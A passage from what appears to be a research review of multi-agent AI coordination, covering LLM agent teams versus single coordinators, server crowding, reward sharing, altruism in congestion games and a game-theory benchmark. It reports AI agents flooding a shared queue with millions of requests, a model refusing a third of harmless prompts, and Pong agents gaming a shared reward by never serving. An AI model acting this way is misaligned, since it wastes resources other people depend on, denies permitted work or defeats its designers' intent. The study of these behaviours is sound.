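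Messaging did not help most clinic teams. On the play-throughs that both kinds of team completed, silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and peer-to-peer teams 69.5%. Silent agents could still read the shared calendar and leave notes on patients' records, so they could pass on information without sending messages. The computing environment had no such notes, which may be one reason silent teams did so badly there.

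Agents can sometimes avoid clashes without exchanging messages. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that had to divide goals among themselves and sometimes picked the same one. With five of seven models, the agents independently agreed on how to settle more than 90% of these conflicts on the first attempt. Teams that settled conflicts this way finished sooner on average than teams that used a fixed rule, but with the two Llama models they were slower than a simple greedy method.

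The clinic comparison is biased towards the coordinator. While developing the scenarios, the researchers selected ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80% of the time, to make sure the tasks were within one agent's ability. They did not select for scenarios that a team could handle.

### Remedies, and why some teams overtook the coordinator

To improve the teams' scores in the computing environment, the researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, while every user kept a separate agent. Some leads only gave advice, and others were the only agent able to change jobs. Every version of the lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, both kinds of lead outperformed the coordinator in teams serving four and eight users.

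Naming a lead was not enough in the merge queue. These are the results for the hardest scenario:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Written charter, no lead | 81% | 58% |
| Agents know the priority order, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the last fix drops out | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
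| The same, and the lead drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |

Both teams did worse with a lead who had no guidance. Opus 5 needed only to know which fixes the release manager considered most important, while Sonnet 5 also needed an explicit rule that the last fix on the list drops out and stops using the test machine. The last four rows come from only four or five play-throughs each, so the differences among them are uncertain, but the poor results for an unguided lead come from 18 or more.

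At the clinic, the best remedy was to instruct every agent not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day booking, to act on what it heard about a patient from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively.

These teams overtook the coordinator partly because they received better instructions. The clinic coordinator never saw the three booking rules, and the merge-queue coordinator never saw the priority order. In the computing environment, the lead was told to put the budget where it does the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the same guidance might improve too, but the researchers did not test one. The results show that separate agents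 can recover most or all of the loss, but not that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed coordinator.

Appointing a lead agent did not help the personal assistants. The researchers reran play-throughs in which teams had failed. With Opus 5, teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with no changes and 47.4% when only the lead could place the order. The lead could still order before reading the request. Blocking the order until the ordering agent had read all its messages raised the rate to 73.1%. The pattern was the same with Sonnet 5.

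Written house rules helped less reliably than the block. They told agents not to change another person's items without permission and not to order until everyone had chosen something. In new play-throughs, the rules raised success from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. But more than 90% of the unwanted changes to another person's items came before that person's agent had sent any message, so agents often broke the rule about permission.

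### Are differing goals to blame?

When a team of agents replaces a coordinator, each agent serves one user, knows only part of the facts, and has no clear responsibility for the whole. Studies of teams with a single goal help separate the effects of these changes, because those teams can also fail when information is partial or responsibility is unclear.

The teams that Park and colleagues tested shared one payoff but still did worse when each member held only part of the necessary facts. The clinic gaps for Sonnet 5 and the GPT models are similar, since most of the loss appeared only when the facts were divided among the agents.

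In their sepsis project, Srinivasan and colleagues also tried telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This did not reliably close the gap with a single agent, but having one safety lead with a written specification did. This matches the results in the computing environment, where a lead with clear priorities raised the score although the users' goals stayed the same, and in the merge queue, where a lead without guidance was useless or worse.

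The merge-queue charter is the closest test of whether differing goals are the main obstacle. It instructed the four agents to treat their fixes as one release, order them by value for the machine time they used, and give up the machine if a fix could not be ready in time. If differing goals were the main obstacle, the charter should have helped consistently. In the hardest scenario, it raised Opus 5's score from 65% to 81% but Sonnet 5's only from 55% to 58%. In the two easier scenarios, the Opus 5 team scored slightly lower with the charter (86% in both) than without it (89% and 91%). As the previous section showed, agents do not always act on a group goal, so the charter may have changed their instructions more than their behaviour.

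Differing goals still matter, but less directly. An agent that serves only Viktor has no reason to learn how urgent Nadia's jobs are, and no obvious right to stop Omar's. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the users' requests allowed useful compromises. The problem would be harder if two users both refused to give way, and a priority order would then settle the dispute in one user's favour. A cleaner experiment would keep the agents, facts and tools the same and change only whether each agent's instructions name its own user's goal or the group's.

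Teams also have trouble setting priorities when everyone wants the same result. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of language models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than the comparison standard even when they knew which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between opinions, and larger teams did so more. Compromise would work badly when a shared computing budget can finish only a third of the jobs, because running a third of every job would not be useful.

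Coordinators also have limits. In the computing environment, even the Opus 5 coordinator reached only 64% of the best plan. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers have implicitly optimised most assistants to satisfy one dominant user. The coordinators in *Worse Together* were also given every user's request, whereas a real one may have to ask for them. Park and colleagues found that Qwen3 teams did 17.8 points worse on financial problems when a coordinator chose and questioned the speakers than when members spoke in turn. The difference grew to 31.4 points when one member held nearly all the facts, partly because the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only some of them.

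### Nine agents and two servers

The next experiment is simpler. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to get it processed. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B, or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could handle, the jobs it processed were selected by lottery. The agents had identical instructions to complete their own jobs, and none had a group goal.

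Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was out of order for the first two rounds and could process six jobs per round after that. The status report the agents saw was two rounds old, so it still showed A as broken after A had recovered.

The agents' first difficulty was discovering that A had recovered. In one test, 12 agents had a free choice in the first round after the recovery. With only the basic instructions, no copy of Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna tried A. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might recover once and stay available. With this addition, 99% of the Haiku agents and 58% of the Luna agents tried A when they received a detailed status report, but about 1% of each did when they received a compact report that gave the same capacities.

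The second difficulty appeared once everyone knew. For the final round, the researchers set up a situation with nine unfinished jobs and gave all nine agents the same record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b agents choose B, the number of jobs completed is:

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents choose server A, then C = 6 + 0 = 6, and server B is idle. If seven choose A and two choose B, then C = 6 + 2 = 8, the most the servers can process.

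Crowding onto A does not even serve the agents' own interests. If the other eight all choose A, an agent that joins them succeeds with probability 6/9, but it would certainly succeed at B, so everyone choosing A is not a Nash equilibrium. With seven agents at A and two at B, nobody can gain by switching. Moving from A to B would lower an agent's chance of success from 6/7 to 2/3, and moving from B to A would lower it from 1 to 3/4. This split is stable and produces the most successes possible in total, but there are 36 ways to choose the two agents that go to B, and the agents can't tell from their identical instructions which two should go.

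Identical agents that cannot communicate can do no better than choose at random. If each chooses A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when p ≈ 0.74. Even then, all eight possible jobs are completed only a little more than half the time.

No model reached 7.40 in the main comparison, which had 24 groups per model. Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average, and GPT-6 Luna completed 6.04. Nearly every agent in these four models chose A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents instead favoured the smaller server, B, and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

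The shared record still helped some groups. With GPT-6.1 Sol, average completions rose from 2.12 without the record to 6.00 with it. The record showed the agents where capacity was available, but not how to divide it. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents remained did not solve the problem. Haiku always chose A anyway, and Luna chose A more often with one report layout and less often with the other.

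### Why different numbers helped

The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Some groups received the same number for all nine agents, and others received nine different ones. Both conditions used exactly the same set of prompts, arranged into groups differently. The table gives the average number of jobs completed in the final round:

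| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all groups, GPT-6.1 Sol's agents chose A about equally often with shared and with different numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the gain came from how the choices were distributed within each group. In a related test, agents never chose B in the 150 decisions with a number below 0.7 but chose it in 44 of the 66 with a higher number, which suggests they used the number roughly as a threshold. If everyone has the number 0.9, such a rule can send most of the group to B, which can process only two jobs. If the numbers differ, the few agents with high numbers go to B and the rest go to A.

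This remedy depends on the model. Haiku and Luna mostly ignored the number, and Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained one. The improvement is also only an average. With different numbers, 9 of 24 Sol groups and 13 of 24 Gemini groups completed all eight jobs, compared with no Sol groups and one Gemini group when the number was the same.

Instructions can give agents an explicit rule for using the number instead of leaving that to the model. When agents with a number below 0.22 were told to choose B and all others to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A partial rule told some agents to choose B and let the rest choose freely. It raised Haiku's jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also chose B.

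Giving every agent the same warning tends to fail for the same reason as giving every agent the same number. In an earlier experiment by the same team, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents chose between two roads after hearing that others might follow the same advice. Congestion persisted because all the agents received the same warning and reasoned about it in similar ways.

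*DPBench* (2026) studied a related failure called deadlock, in which agents each wait for something another holds. Prompts that put the resources in a fixed order, or gave agents different roles to break the symmetry, eliminated deadlock. A single round of messages just before the agents acted did not reliably reduce it.

### When does crowding waste work?

Sending every job to one server is harmless if that server can handle them before the deadline. Ezaki and colleagues give a formula for the number of jobs lost when all n agents choose A. Here a and b are the capacities of the two servers and h is the number of rounds left:

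G = min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

In the basic case, n = 9, a = 6, b = 2 and h = 1, so G = 8 − 6 = 2. G is zero if only six jobs are left or if there is a second round. If A can process only three jobs, G is again 2, because the servers could complete five jobs and A alone completes three. Haiku's agents always chose A, and their losses matched the formula in all four cases. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) uses a different set-up and reaches a compatible conclusion, that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depends on the ratio of capacity to population.

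The agents in these tests could make only one request per round. Without a limit on requests, crowding can use up the resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

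Asking more often probably gave an agent a better chance of getting a free slot, but if every agent does so, none gains an advantage and the extra traffic burdens them all. This makes the queue more like a social dilemma than the two-server task, where an agent could have helped both itself and the group by choosing the other server. Different private numbers would not remove the incentive to send more requests. A limit on requests would remove it, and an enforceable agreement (covered in a later section) might too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

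## How do outcomes change as rewards move from opposed to shared?

Researchers can vary how much two agents' rewards overlap while keeping the rest of the environment fixed. Giving agents a larger stake in each other's success makes cooperation more attractive, and in some games it guarantees the best outcome. In other games, it creates poor equilibria that selfish agents would abandon.

### Pong with adjustable scoring

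An early experiment of this kind used Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play it from the screen image. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. An agent that missed the ball always received −1, and the researchers varied the scorer's reward, ρ:

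| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

At ρ = 1 the game is ordinary Pong, which is zero-sum. At ρ = −1 both agents lose a point whenever the ball goes out, which makes it a common-payoff game. In between, each lost ball subtracts (1 − ρ)/2 from each agent's reward and moves (1 + ρ)/2 from the loser to the scorer. These two amounts are the common and conflict parts described in the first section.

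After training, each pair played ten games. The researchers counted how many times the agents hit the ball before one of them scored and how many times it bounced off a wall between hits. They also measured how many frames passed before the agent that had just scored served again. An agent that never chose to serve would still serve through a random action after a little over 400 frames.

| ρ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time (frames) |
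|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Behaviour changed unevenly as the reward changed. Rallies became shorter as ρ fell from 0.5 to 0, and at ρ = −0.5 they were still shorter than in the fully competitive game. Between −0.5 and −0.75 they became more than sixty times longer. At ρ = −0.75 the agents had found a new strategy, in which both moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, potentially forever. They reached this position only in some rallies, which is why the spread is so large. The ± figures describe variation across ten test games, so they do not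 show how much results would differ in a second training run.

The cooperative agents also learned to avoid serving. When ρ is zero or less, an agent can never earn a positive reward, so it does best by delaying the next rally. The designers wanted long rallies, but the shared reward gave the agents just as much reason not to start one.

The point at which cooperation appears depends on the learning method as well as the game. In the zero-sum version, two equally skilled agents should expect a future reward of about zero, but both networks usually predicted about 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that more accurate estimates might have produced cooperation at a higher ρ. The algorithm they used was new in 2015, and later methods have reduced this kind of overestimation.

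### How much of its reward can an agent keep?

Another way to align agents is to leave the game's rewards alone and redistribute them afterwards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a scheme called reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives:

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

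The total reward stays the same. At s = 1 each agent's reward is unchanged, and at s = 1/n every agent receives the group's average reward, so the game becomes a common-payoff game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2. These are agent 1's rewards after the exchange:

| Share kept | Both cooperate | Only agent 1 cooperates | Only agent 1 defects | Both defect |
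|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3s by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when s ≤ 2/3. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 3(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, which gives the same condition. When s = 2/3, both choices give agent 1 the same reward, and when s is lower, agent 1 does better by cooperating whatever agent 2 does.

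Splitting the game into common and conflict parts gives the same answer. Reward exchange between two agents leaves the common part unchanged and multiplies the conflict part by 2s − 1. In this game, the conflict part was three times as large as the common part before the exchange. At s = 2/3 the multiplier is 1/3, which makes the two parts equal.

Willis and colleagues call the largest share that still makes cooperation the best choice the game's self-interest level. A high level means that agents need only a small stake in each other's success. In their own version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives its partner 3 points instead of 2, and the level is 3/4. More generally, suppose that cooperating costs an agent d and gives the others a total of c, divided equally among them. The self-interest level is then:

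s* = c/[c + d(n − 1)]

With c = 2 and d = 1, two agents can each keep 2/3 of their rewards, three can keep 1/2 and ten can keep only 2/11, or about 18%. In a larger group, each agent receives a smaller share of the benefit from another agent's cooperation, so it has less to offer in return.

### Sharing with the agents that matter

Equal sharing can make agents give away more than necessary when each affects only some of the others. Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each cooperator gives 3 points to the next agent. With equal sharing, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If each instead gives a quarter of its reward to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, and nothing to the other, each can keep 3/4. In a larger ring, each agent can still keep 3/4 this way, while the most it can keep under equal sharing falls towards zero as the ring grows.

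Targeted sharing has no such advantage when every agent affects all the others equally. In an intermediate case, where every agent affects all the others but affects nearby ones more, the share of its own reward that each agent can keep levels off at 3/7 as the group grows. Willis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best transfers in any game that meets their definition of a social dilemma. Its running time roughly triples with each added agent, and it took 86 seconds on a laptop for 17 agents.

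Transfers can also determine which agents cooperate. In one three-agent game, the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. If each agent keeps 3/5 of its own reward and splits the rest equally between the other two, all three ways of choosing the cooperators become equilibria, but the agents still have to agree on one. If they choose the defector in advance, unequal transfers can make that arrangement the best choice for every agent, but each then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

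These schemes require agents that pursue their own reward competently, a currency that all of them value equally and a way to enforce the transfers. Even then, an agent may have no reason to agree. In the game of Chicken, where each agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but worst if both defect, an agent that expects its partner to give way would lose by agreeing to share. The self-interest level also concerns only the total reward, not whether the final division is fair.

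### Estimates from learned behaviour

In a larger simulated world, nobody can list every possible strategy, so no simple formula gives the self-interest level. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead estimated it by training agents at lower and lower values of s. They used environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test worlds. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the same patch, and an empty patch never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some of the seven agents clean a polluted river, which earns them no points directly.

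The researchers first trained selfish agents, starting with one and gradually adding more. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but performance collapsed with five to seven. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit but shares the damage to future growth with everyone else, so it bears less of that damage in a larger group.

They then lowered s step by step, starting from these selfish agents, so the agents had to escape a poor outcome, which is harder than avoiding one from the start. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the group's total reward near the point of change, over the five training runs.

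| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep with a result not statistically worse than the best one. The estimate is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as an apple for any one of the others. These estimates are coarse because they come from five training runs and a few values of the share.

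In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. Its entire reward came from its share of the apples that others picked.

In a separate test, the researchers started from agents that had learned the environment alone. Agents then trained at the estimated self-interest level scored higher than those that shared all rewards equally (s = 0.14 for seven agents), although both groups cooperated. The researchers suggest that an agent with a fully shared reward finds it harder to tell which of its own actions mattered. Agents with slightly more self-interest than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

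A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma, although it looked like one. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 point to the eater, or green ones, which give 2 points divided among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward here. Green mushrooms serve even a selfish agent best, because it later benefits when the others eat the extra green ones that grow. Agents that trained in the full group from the start never discovered this and ate almost only red ones. They did poorly because they had not learned what was good for them, so a low total alone does not show that agents' interests conflict.

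*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers a platform for making such comparisons more systematically. It keeps a game's payoffs separate from the rewards used in training, so researchers can train agents on the same game with private rewards, fully cooperative rewards, or "integrated" rewards based on how much the agents depend on each other. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments under every reward setting, with seven random seeds each. For some algorithms, whether training broke down numerically depended on the reward setting. Comparisons of outcomes therefore have to separate the reward's effect on incentives from its effect on the learning process.

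### When altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse

Reward exchange resolves these social dilemmas because cooperating raises the total reward whatever the other agents do, so an agent with a large enough stake in the total will always cooperate. In many games, including the stag hunt discussed earlier, cooperating does not always raise the total. If both hunters are hunting hares and one switches to the stag alone, the total falls from 6 to 4. Hunting hares therefore remains an equilibrium even if the hunters split everything equally, because each gets 3 while both hunt hares and would get only 2 by switching alone. Sharing does make hunting the stag risk-dominant once each hunter gives away more than a quarter of its reward.

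Greater sharing can even create a poor equilibrium where selfish agents would have none. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, analyse this in congestion games, where agents choose among resources that become slower as more agents use them. They give each agent an altruism level α and have it minimise:

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost

A selfish agent has α = 0 and a fully altruistic one has α = 1. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the same as reward exchange with s = 1/[1 + α(n − 1)], so the threshold of s = 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to α = 1/2.

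The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For congestion games with linear delays, its largest possible value when all agents have the same α is:

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

This is 5/2 for selfish agents and 3 for fully altruistic ones. An example adapted from Chen and colleagues shows how this happens. Three drivers share three main roads (A, B and C) and three side streets (a, b and c). Each car on a main road adds 2 minutes to the travel time of every car on it, so two cars take 4 minutes each. Each car on a side street adds 1 minute.

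| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, a | B, C, b |
| 2 | B, b | A, C, c |
| 3 | C, c | A, B, a |

If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a road and each trip takes 3 minutes. Suppose instead that all three start on the long routes and switch one at a time:

| Drivers on short routes | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
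| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| All | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A selfish driver 1 switches to the short route because its own trip becomes a minute shorter. The short route is better for every selfish driver whatever the other two do, so selfish drivers reach the optimum of 9. A fully altruistic driver 1 also counts the minute that switching would add to driver 3's trip, so it has no reason to move. All three can then remain on the long routes, where their total travel time is three times the minimum.

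The altruistic drivers are stuck only because switching routes would leave the total travel time unchanged, but a small change to the example makes the equilibrium strict. If side streets take 1.1 minutes per car, driver 1 would raise the total from 27.3 to 27.5 minutes by switching, even though its own trip would be shorter. As in the common-payoff games discussed earlier, several agents must change together to reach the best outcome.

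Selfish drivers can also get stuck on the long route, but in a different network. If main roads also take 1 minute per car, each trip takes 5 minutes when everyone is on the long route, and a driver that switches alone still needs 5 minutes. The trips then total 15 minutes, compared with 6 at best, which gives the ratio of 5/2. The formula therefore compares the worst network for selfish drivers with the worst network for altruistic ones, and does not mean that altruism would harm drivers in a typical network.

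The bound on the best equilibrium, by contrast, improves with altruism. Chen and colleagues prove that in linear congestion games the best equilibrium costs at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 for selfish agents (α = 0) to 1 for fully altruistic ones (α = 1). More altruism therefore makes the optimum easier to sustain, but it can also leave agents further from it, so which equilibrium they reach matters more.

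### Where altruism helps

The effect on the worst equilibrium varies across types of game:

| Type of game | Selfish agents | Fully altruistic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion, linear delays | 5/2 | 3 |
| Congestion, each agent picks one resource from the same list | 4/3 | 1 |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 |
| Cost sharing among n agents | n | No limit |

In the second type, each agent might send one job to any of several servers whose delays grow linearly with use. Altruism helps here because an agent's move affects only the server it leaves and the one it joins, and when agents are fully altruistic, every equilibrium in which none of them randomises is optimal. Altruism does not help agents that choose at random. Suppose n agents each pick one of n identical servers with equal probability. This is an equilibrium at any level of altruism, and its expected cost is 2n − 1, compared with n if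 each agent had its own server. Like the agents in the two-server experiment, these agents need a way to make different choices, which altruism does not provide.

In a utility game, agents choose resources, such as sites for facilities, and the total value has diminishing returns. Suppose agent 1 can build at either of two sites, and agent 2 can build at the first site or do nothing. A second facility on the same site adds no value. If agent 1 builds at the first site and agent 2 does nothing, the total value is 1. Neither agent can raise the total alone, but it would rise to 2 if agent 1 moved to the second site and agent 2 built at the first. The outcome with a total of 1 remains an equilibrium however altruistic the agents are.

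Cost sharing has the worst result. Suppose two half-altruistic agents (α = 1/2) share a facility that costs 4 when one that costs 1 would serve them both just as well. A selfish agent would switch to the cheaper facility, paying 1 instead of 2. But the other agent would have to pay the full 4, raising the total from 4 to 5. A half-altruistic agent gives this increase of 1 the same weight as its own saving of 1, so it gains nothing by switching. Both agents can therefore stay, at four times the necessary cost. With higher altruism, even greater waste can be stable.

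### Selfish and altruistic drivers on the same roads

A designer may control only some of the agents, such as one company's self-driving cars. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies traffic with so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects delays. Selfish drivers take the quickest route, while altruistic drivers also count the delay they add for others. If all drivers are altruistic, the total delay is always the lowest possible. This differs from the three-driver example because traffic can shift gradually when each driver's effect is so small, and with the delay functions Brown considers, gradual improvements lead all the way to the optimum.

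A mixture can be worse than either extreme. Suppose half the drivers are altruistic and three roads lead to the city:

- Road 1 always takes 20 minutes, and everyone can use it.
- Road 2 takes 20x minutes, where x is the fraction of all traffic on it, and everyone can use it.
- Road 3 always takes 10 minutes, but only the selfish drivers can use it.

If the altruistic drivers behaved selfishly, they would take road 2 and the others would take road 3, so every trip would take 10 minutes. But with half of all traffic on road 2, an additional driver there adds a total of 10 minutes to other drivers' trips. An altruistic driver includes this delay and so counts road 2 as 20 minutes, the same as road 1. The altruistic drivers may therefore all take road 1, leaving road 2 to the selfish drivers, who would have had an equally fast trip on road 3. The average trip then takes 15 minutes.

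Brown proves that, in networks with linear delays built by joining roads end to end or side by side, adding altruists can raise total delay to at most 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish. The potential harm is greatest when altruists make up half the traffic. When all traffic is selfish and delays are linear, total delay is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. A mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can do more harm when delays rise more steeply with traffic.

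The harm in this example depends on the altruistic drivers having no access to road 3. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that replacing selfish drivers with altruistic ones never increases total delay in the same kind of network if all drivers have access to the same routes and those include every route the roads physically allow. A company that wants its cars to reduce congestion would therefore need to check which routes are open to them as well as how they choose among them.

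### Competitive and cooperative instructions

With language models, researchers can change the instructed objective and leave everything else the same. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) did this with five small open-weight models in a simulated economy. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative condition.

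An agent spends energy on every token it generates, and larger models use more per token. It earns energy by answering multiple-choice questions, which are worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Agents that correctly answer the same question split the reward. Each round, the agents recommend actions to each other and then choose independently. An agent with no energy left becomes inactive until another agent donates some. The competitive condition is not zero-sum, since one agent can earn energy without taking it from another.

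Each simulation lasted up to 30 rounds, and both conditions used the same five random seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs. The last column shows how often an agent chose to donate in the cooperative condition; no agent donated in the competitive one.

| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, cooperative | Donations |
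|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 23.8 ± 8.8 | 1.39 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.26 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 1.13 ± 0.18 | 0.91 ± 0.28 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 28.8 ± 2.7 | 1.42 ± 0.53 | 0.86 ± 0.20 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 ± 9.5 | 19.2 ± 2.6 | 0.55 ± 0.29 | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 10.4 ± 1.7 | 0.38 ± 0.17 | 0.36 ± 0.15 | 0% |

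The cooperative instruction changed behaviour but did not make the group more productive. The smaller models gave energy to the two larger ones, which stayed active for longer. But the larger models earned less than half of what they spent, so reviving them was a poor way to raise the group's total. The five agents' combined active rounds rose only from an average of 109 to 112, out of a possible 150.

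In the cooperative condition, every model spent more energy than it earned on average. The group did not necessarily end with less energy, because Hansen and colleagues attribute part of the lower ratios of earnings to spending to donations, which move energy between agents. But Nemotron's ratio fell even though it rarely donated, partly because it attempted more hard questions and often failed them.

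The effect of the instruction also depended on how much energy each token used. When all models used the same amount of energy per token, none ran out and none donated in either condition. With the cooperative instruction, three of the five models earned more per unit of energy and two earned less.

Without the round of recommendations, agents chose the same question about 21 times per run in both conditions, compared with 13 times in the competitive condition and 9 in the cooperative condition when they could talk. They still generally stayed active for longer, because they spent no energy on discussion.

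Each condition had five runs and the standard deviations were large, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models are also much weaker than the leading ones, and newer versions of Qwen have since appeared. The clearest result, the increase in donations, shows that these agents responded to a shared goal, though they were much less able to judge which actions would achieve it.

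## Do language-model agents cooperate when defecting pays?

In the road game described earlier, two cars that choose different sides can fix the mistake if either one switches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is stable because neither agent can do better by switching alone. An agent that learns its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting, so information alone does not solve the problem. Language models' behavior in such games varies greatly with the model and with how the problem is worded.

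### Shared and conflicting interests in one benchmark

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories, each structured as one of six two-player games. The stories were based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of the repository's 1,612 entries as involving several parties making strategic choices, and matched each of these to the games that could describe it, three on average. It then wrote a story for each of the 1,816 matches and graded the stories for realism and fit with the game. The researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

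In one Prisoner's Dilemma story, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development, while a rival state faces the same choice. Each model advises the two sides separately, and the researchers combine its answers into a joint action. The "best outcome" columns below show how often this joint action had the highest total payoff, and the equilibrium column shows how often it was a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions. In the No Conflict game, each side has one action that is best whatever the other does. In the Coordination game, the two sides only need to choose the same action.

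| Game | Best outcome, average | Best outcome, lowest and highest model | Equilibrium, average | Change in best outcome with payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Conflict | 100% | 96%, 100% | 100% | −7 points |
| Coordination | 80% | 50%, 92% | 80% | +18 points |
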